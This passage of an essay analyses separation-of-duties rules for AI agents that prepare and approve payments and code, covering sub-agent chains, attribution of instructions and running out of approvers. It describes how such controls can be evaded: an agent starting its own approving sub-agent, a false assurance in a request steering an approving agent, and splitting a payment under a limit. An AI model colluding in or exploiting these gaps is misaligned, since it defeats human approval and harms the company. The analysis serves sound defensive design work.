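| The same, but Bob only has the agent correct a typing error in the payment reference | allows harmless work | allows harmless work | blocks harmless work | blocks harmless work |
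| The agent prepares for Alice, then approves for Bob, who told it to pass anything that looks sound | blocks collapse | misses collapse | blocks collapse | blocks collapse |
| The same, but Bob reads the payment and has the agent submit his decision | blocks harmless work | allows harmless work | blocks harmless work | blocks harmless work |
| Alice has the agent prepare a payment, and the agent starts a sub-agent that approves it | misses collapse | blocks collapse | blocks collapse | blocks collapse |
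| Alice prepares a payment, and an agent whose standing instructions she wrote approves it with its own permissions | misses collapse | misses collapse | blocks collapse | blocks collapse |
| Alice puts a false assurance in her payment request, and Bob's agent approves because of it | misses collapse | misses collapse | misses collapse | misses collapse |

The instruction rule blocks four of the five collapses, while the performer and source rules block one each. But the instruction rule also blocks both pieces of harmless work, while the source rule blocks neither.

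The combined rule adds two conditions to the instruction rule, though both rules give the same verdicts in every row. One of those conditions, the source condition, is needed to catch the cheque fraud, in which Bob prepared a cheque with Alice's role and she approved it. The instruction rule allows the cheque because each of them directed only one step. The source condition blocks it because both steps used Alice's authority.

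The performer condition adds less, because an agent that carries out both steps normally follows the same standing instructions each time, so both steps are already attributed to their author. The condition is useful if nobody recorded who wrote the instructions. For payments, the combined rule is therefore the best of the four, as long as the company has enough people to satisfy it.

The source rule's results also depend on how the company set up its agents. If the shared agent had its own permissions, the rule would block it from taking both steps, even when Bob had read the payment. But if the sub-agent had its own permissions, the rule would let it approve Alice's payment.

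The harmless case in which Bob reads the payment is easy to fix. If he signs the payment's details himself, the record can list him as the performer, and all four rules allow the approval.

None of the rules handles the false assurance, because Alice's request isn't recorded as an instruction to Bob's agent. If it were, Alice would count as directing the approval of everything she submitted, since an agent can't judge a payment without reading the request, and no agent could ever approve her work. A company may well want that for large payments, but it should then bar agents from approving them.

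Honest text can also steer an agent. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer is more likely to consult a connected tool if the pull request's description refers to something in that tool, such as an incident number. So Alice's description can affect what evidence the reviewer looks at.

### When several people instruct one agent

To apply the instruction rule to Bob's change of bank account, the system must detect that he instructed the agent. For code, GitHub has a mechanical test. It announced in *Copilot coding agent* (2025) that Copilot would change a pull request only when someone with write access mentioned @copilot in a comment, and would treat other comments as notes. When a mention starts new work, GitHub marks the comment with an eyes emoji and adds an event to the pull request's timeline. A company could use these markers to list everyone who redirected Copilot.

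The commits are a less reliable guide. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that the co-author named on every commit is the developer who assigned the task or requested the pull request. If this is literally true, Alice's name appears on code that Bob asked for.

Bob could avoid the test by leaving his idea as a note and letting Alice tell Copilot to follow it. Alice can still reject the idea, so this is less serious than it looks. Human reviewers routinely suggest a change, let the author decide whether to make it, and then approve the result. But when Bob instructs Copilot directly, his change takes effect without anyone else deciding that it should.

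Attribution is harder in a group chat or a spoken conversation. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but came to involve others. Standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role. In these studies, assistants confused speakers and merged different people's beliefs. In spoken use, an assistant could mistake a nearby person for its user and let that person's words alter a request. These errors are one more reason to take each name from the account that sent the message. A shared microphone provides no such account, so spoken instructions are a poor basis for a step that needs a separate approver.

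### Chains of sub-agents

When an agent starts a sub-agent, the record of the sub-agent's step should include everyone who directed the agent above it. If an agent working on step s starts a sub-agent for step s′, then

*I*(s′) = *E*(s′) ∪ *I*(s),

where *E*(s′) is the set of people who wrote the sub-agent's instructions and settings. In the sub-agent case, s is preparing and s′ is approving, so everyone behind the preparation is also behind the approval. The two sets always overlap, however long the chain is, and an agent can never get a valid approval by starting its own approver. If the log listed only the parent agent as the sub-agent's instructor, Alice's name would be missing and the rule would pass the payment.

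In *AuthorityLens*, Chen and colleagues measured what sub-agents can do in existing products. They found that sub-agents started by OpenAI's Codex had the same authority as the main agent. In the coding agent OpenCode, the main agent could bring about 537 of the 599 outcomes tested, and each type of sub-agent it started could bring about all 537 alone. Because these sub-agents duplicate the main agent's authority, starting more of them doesn't increase the number of parties needed to bring about an outcome.

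In the least restrictive mode of Google's Gemini CLI, requiring review by a second model raised the average number of parties needed for an outcome from 1.013 to 1.993. But the method counts every reviewer as a separate party, regardless of how independent it is. If Alice started both models, the method counts two parties even though she is the only person behind the result.

One person can also direct several agents in turn, starting each stage of the work. Suppose Alice asks Copilot to review her pull request, and it comments on a problem. She clicks "Fix with Copilot", and GitHub drafts a comment she can use to have the coding agent fix it. She then asks for another review and, if the company has turned approvals on, Copilot can approve code written to address its own comment.

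Inheriting names reduces the number of people who can approve a change. If three agents contribute to a change, and a different pair of people maintains each agent's instructions, those six people and Alice are all excluded, and none of them can take part in approving it.

### Running out of approvers

Suppose a team has *n* people who are qualified to approve. If *m* of them have directed the agent's work and the company requires *r* approvals, the change can go ahead only if

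*n* − *m* ≥ *r*.

If three people on a team of four have instructed the agent, only one eligible approver remains. The team can then meet a requirement of one approval, but not two.

This could happen often. Suppose Alice starts the agent, and each of her three colleagues independently has a 30% chance of telling it to change something. The chance that nobody is left to approve is only 2.7%, but the chance that fewer than two are left is 21.6%, so a rule requiring two approvals would block about one change in five.

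A comment on one pull request affects only that pull request, but someone who edits the agent's instruction file remains a directing party for as long as the edit is in force. If all four members of the team have edited the file during the year and those edits are still in force, none of them can approve anything the agent prepares.

Researchers studied such dead ends long before AI agents, as part of the workflow satisfiability problem, the problem of determining whether a company can assign people to all the steps of a task without breaking any of its rules. In *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017), dos Santos and Ranise explain that if no valid assignment remains partway through a task, an administrator must either give someone extra permissions, which breaks the policy, or cancel the task.

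The main result is that the question is hard for a computer to answer in general but manageable for tasks with few steps. This also applies to the end-of-task check for borrowed roles. Wang traces the difficulty to a well-known puzzle: colour the points of a network so that linked points get different colours. The points correspond to steps, the colours to people, and the links to rules that two steps need different people. The puzzle is hard when there are many more points than colours, but few companies have tasks with many more steps than employees.

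Wang also gives a shortcut for rules of this kind. If a task has *k* steps and at least *k* people may perform one of them, someone is always free to do that step, because the other steps can occupy at most *k* − 1 people. Software therefore has to search only the steps with fewer than *k* candidates. The shortcut doesn't work for some relations a company might define, such as "has no conflict of interest with", and the problem probably has no comparably fast solution for these.

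The instruction rule is easy to apply once an agent's pull request is ready. It removes everyone who instructed the agent from the list of possible approvers, and two people must remain to give the two required approvals. But the list shrinks while people work. The team may have three eligible approvers on Monday and one by Wednesday, because two of them have told the agent to fix something.

This resembles what Wang calls decremental resiliency, the ability to finish a task even if some people drop out during it and don't return. A colleague who instructs the agent has in effect dropped out, because she can no longer act as an approver. To allow for *t* absent colleagues as well, the team needs at least *m* + *t* + *r* people. For example, if three people instruct the agent, one is on holiday and two approvals are required, the team needs at least six people.

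dos Santos and Ranise describe software that monitors a task as it runs and permits a step only if people can still complete the rest. A code platform could use the same idea to warn Bob, before his comment reaches the agent, that he is the last eligible approver. He could then leave a note for Alice instead. This would cost very little and would prevent many of the dead ends.

This research assumes an answer to the attribution question, so it doesn't settle it. The survey describes software agents as executing on behalf of humans. In *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (2015), a person or an agent under a person's control triggers each step. Both works give each step one responsible user. If several parties instructed the agent, the software would have to check a set of names for each step.

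### Keeping enough approvers

A company could bar only the people who gave substantive instructions, so Bob could correct a typing error and still approve the payment. For payments, software can identify many substantive instructions by comparing the payee, account and amount before and after each one, and bar anyone whose instruction changed any of them.

Code has no such list of important fields. Changing "<" to "<=" adds one character and may let through a payment that the old code rejected. Correcting the spelling of a setting's name may switch off the feature it controls. An instruction can also matter because it prevents a change. If Bob tells the agent not to touch the login check, he may stop it from fixing a flaw, and a comparison of the two versions won't reveal this. Another model could classify instructions as substantive or not, but Bob chooses the wording and could split one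 important change into several that each look minor.

Standing instructions raise the same difficulty. One of GitHub's sample instructions tells Copilot to write its reviews in Spanish. If Alice had added that line, a rule that counts every author would reject Copilot's approval of her code, which would be absurd. The safest compromise is to keep a short list of harmless instructions, such as the language of replies, and treat everything else as substantive.

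A company that requires two approvals could instead accept them from two people who instructed the agent, provided both examine and approve the final version. SLSA's highest level for source code allows this in counting who has agreed to a change. If Alice requested the payment and Bob changed the account, Alice checks the new account and Bob checks her request. In the team of four, any two of the three people who instructed the agent could approve, and none of them could complete the payment alone. But each would be judging work that was partly their own, and Alice might accept Bob's change because she wanted the payment to go out. A colleague who had no part in the work would be a better check, but this arrangement is much safer than an administrator's override.

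Reviewers could also come from outside the team. Wang shows that adding people with the same permissions as existing users never violates a static separation policy, so a company can add approvers without giving anyone a forbidden combination of permissions. But an outsider may not know which suppliers are real or why the code works as it does, and may approve whatever looks tidy. Two teams that regularly review each other's work may also start approving it as a favour. Outside reviewers are most useful when the company gives them something specific to check, such as whether the supplier exists.

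Exempting low-risk changes would leave reviewers more time for riskier ones, but the company then has to decide who rates the risk. Cursor's approving agent has a setting for the highest risk it may approve, and in the output that Reid_Greer posted, the agent rated a change as low risk after finding no approval policy written by the team. Alice can influence such a rating through the text and code she submits. Limits based on amounts or file paths are harder to get around, though she could still split a £9,000 payment into ten of £900 to stay below a £1,000 limit. To prevent this, the company should add up the payments to each supplier before applying the exemption.

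Finally, the company could let the work go ahead and review it afterwards. It would still need an independent reviewer, but it could wait for one to return from holiday. Wang and colleagues describe a formal version of this, an end-of-task check. Both work only if the company can undo the result.

A single fraud is also likely to succeed if the company only reviews a sample of payments afterwards. If it reviews a random 10%, an invented invoice has a 90% chance of escaping review. If Alice submits one every month for a year, reviewers have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one, but by then most of the money may be gone. Later review is therefore reasonable for the wording of a web page, which a colleague can change back, but it is a poor substitute for a second approver on a bank transfer.
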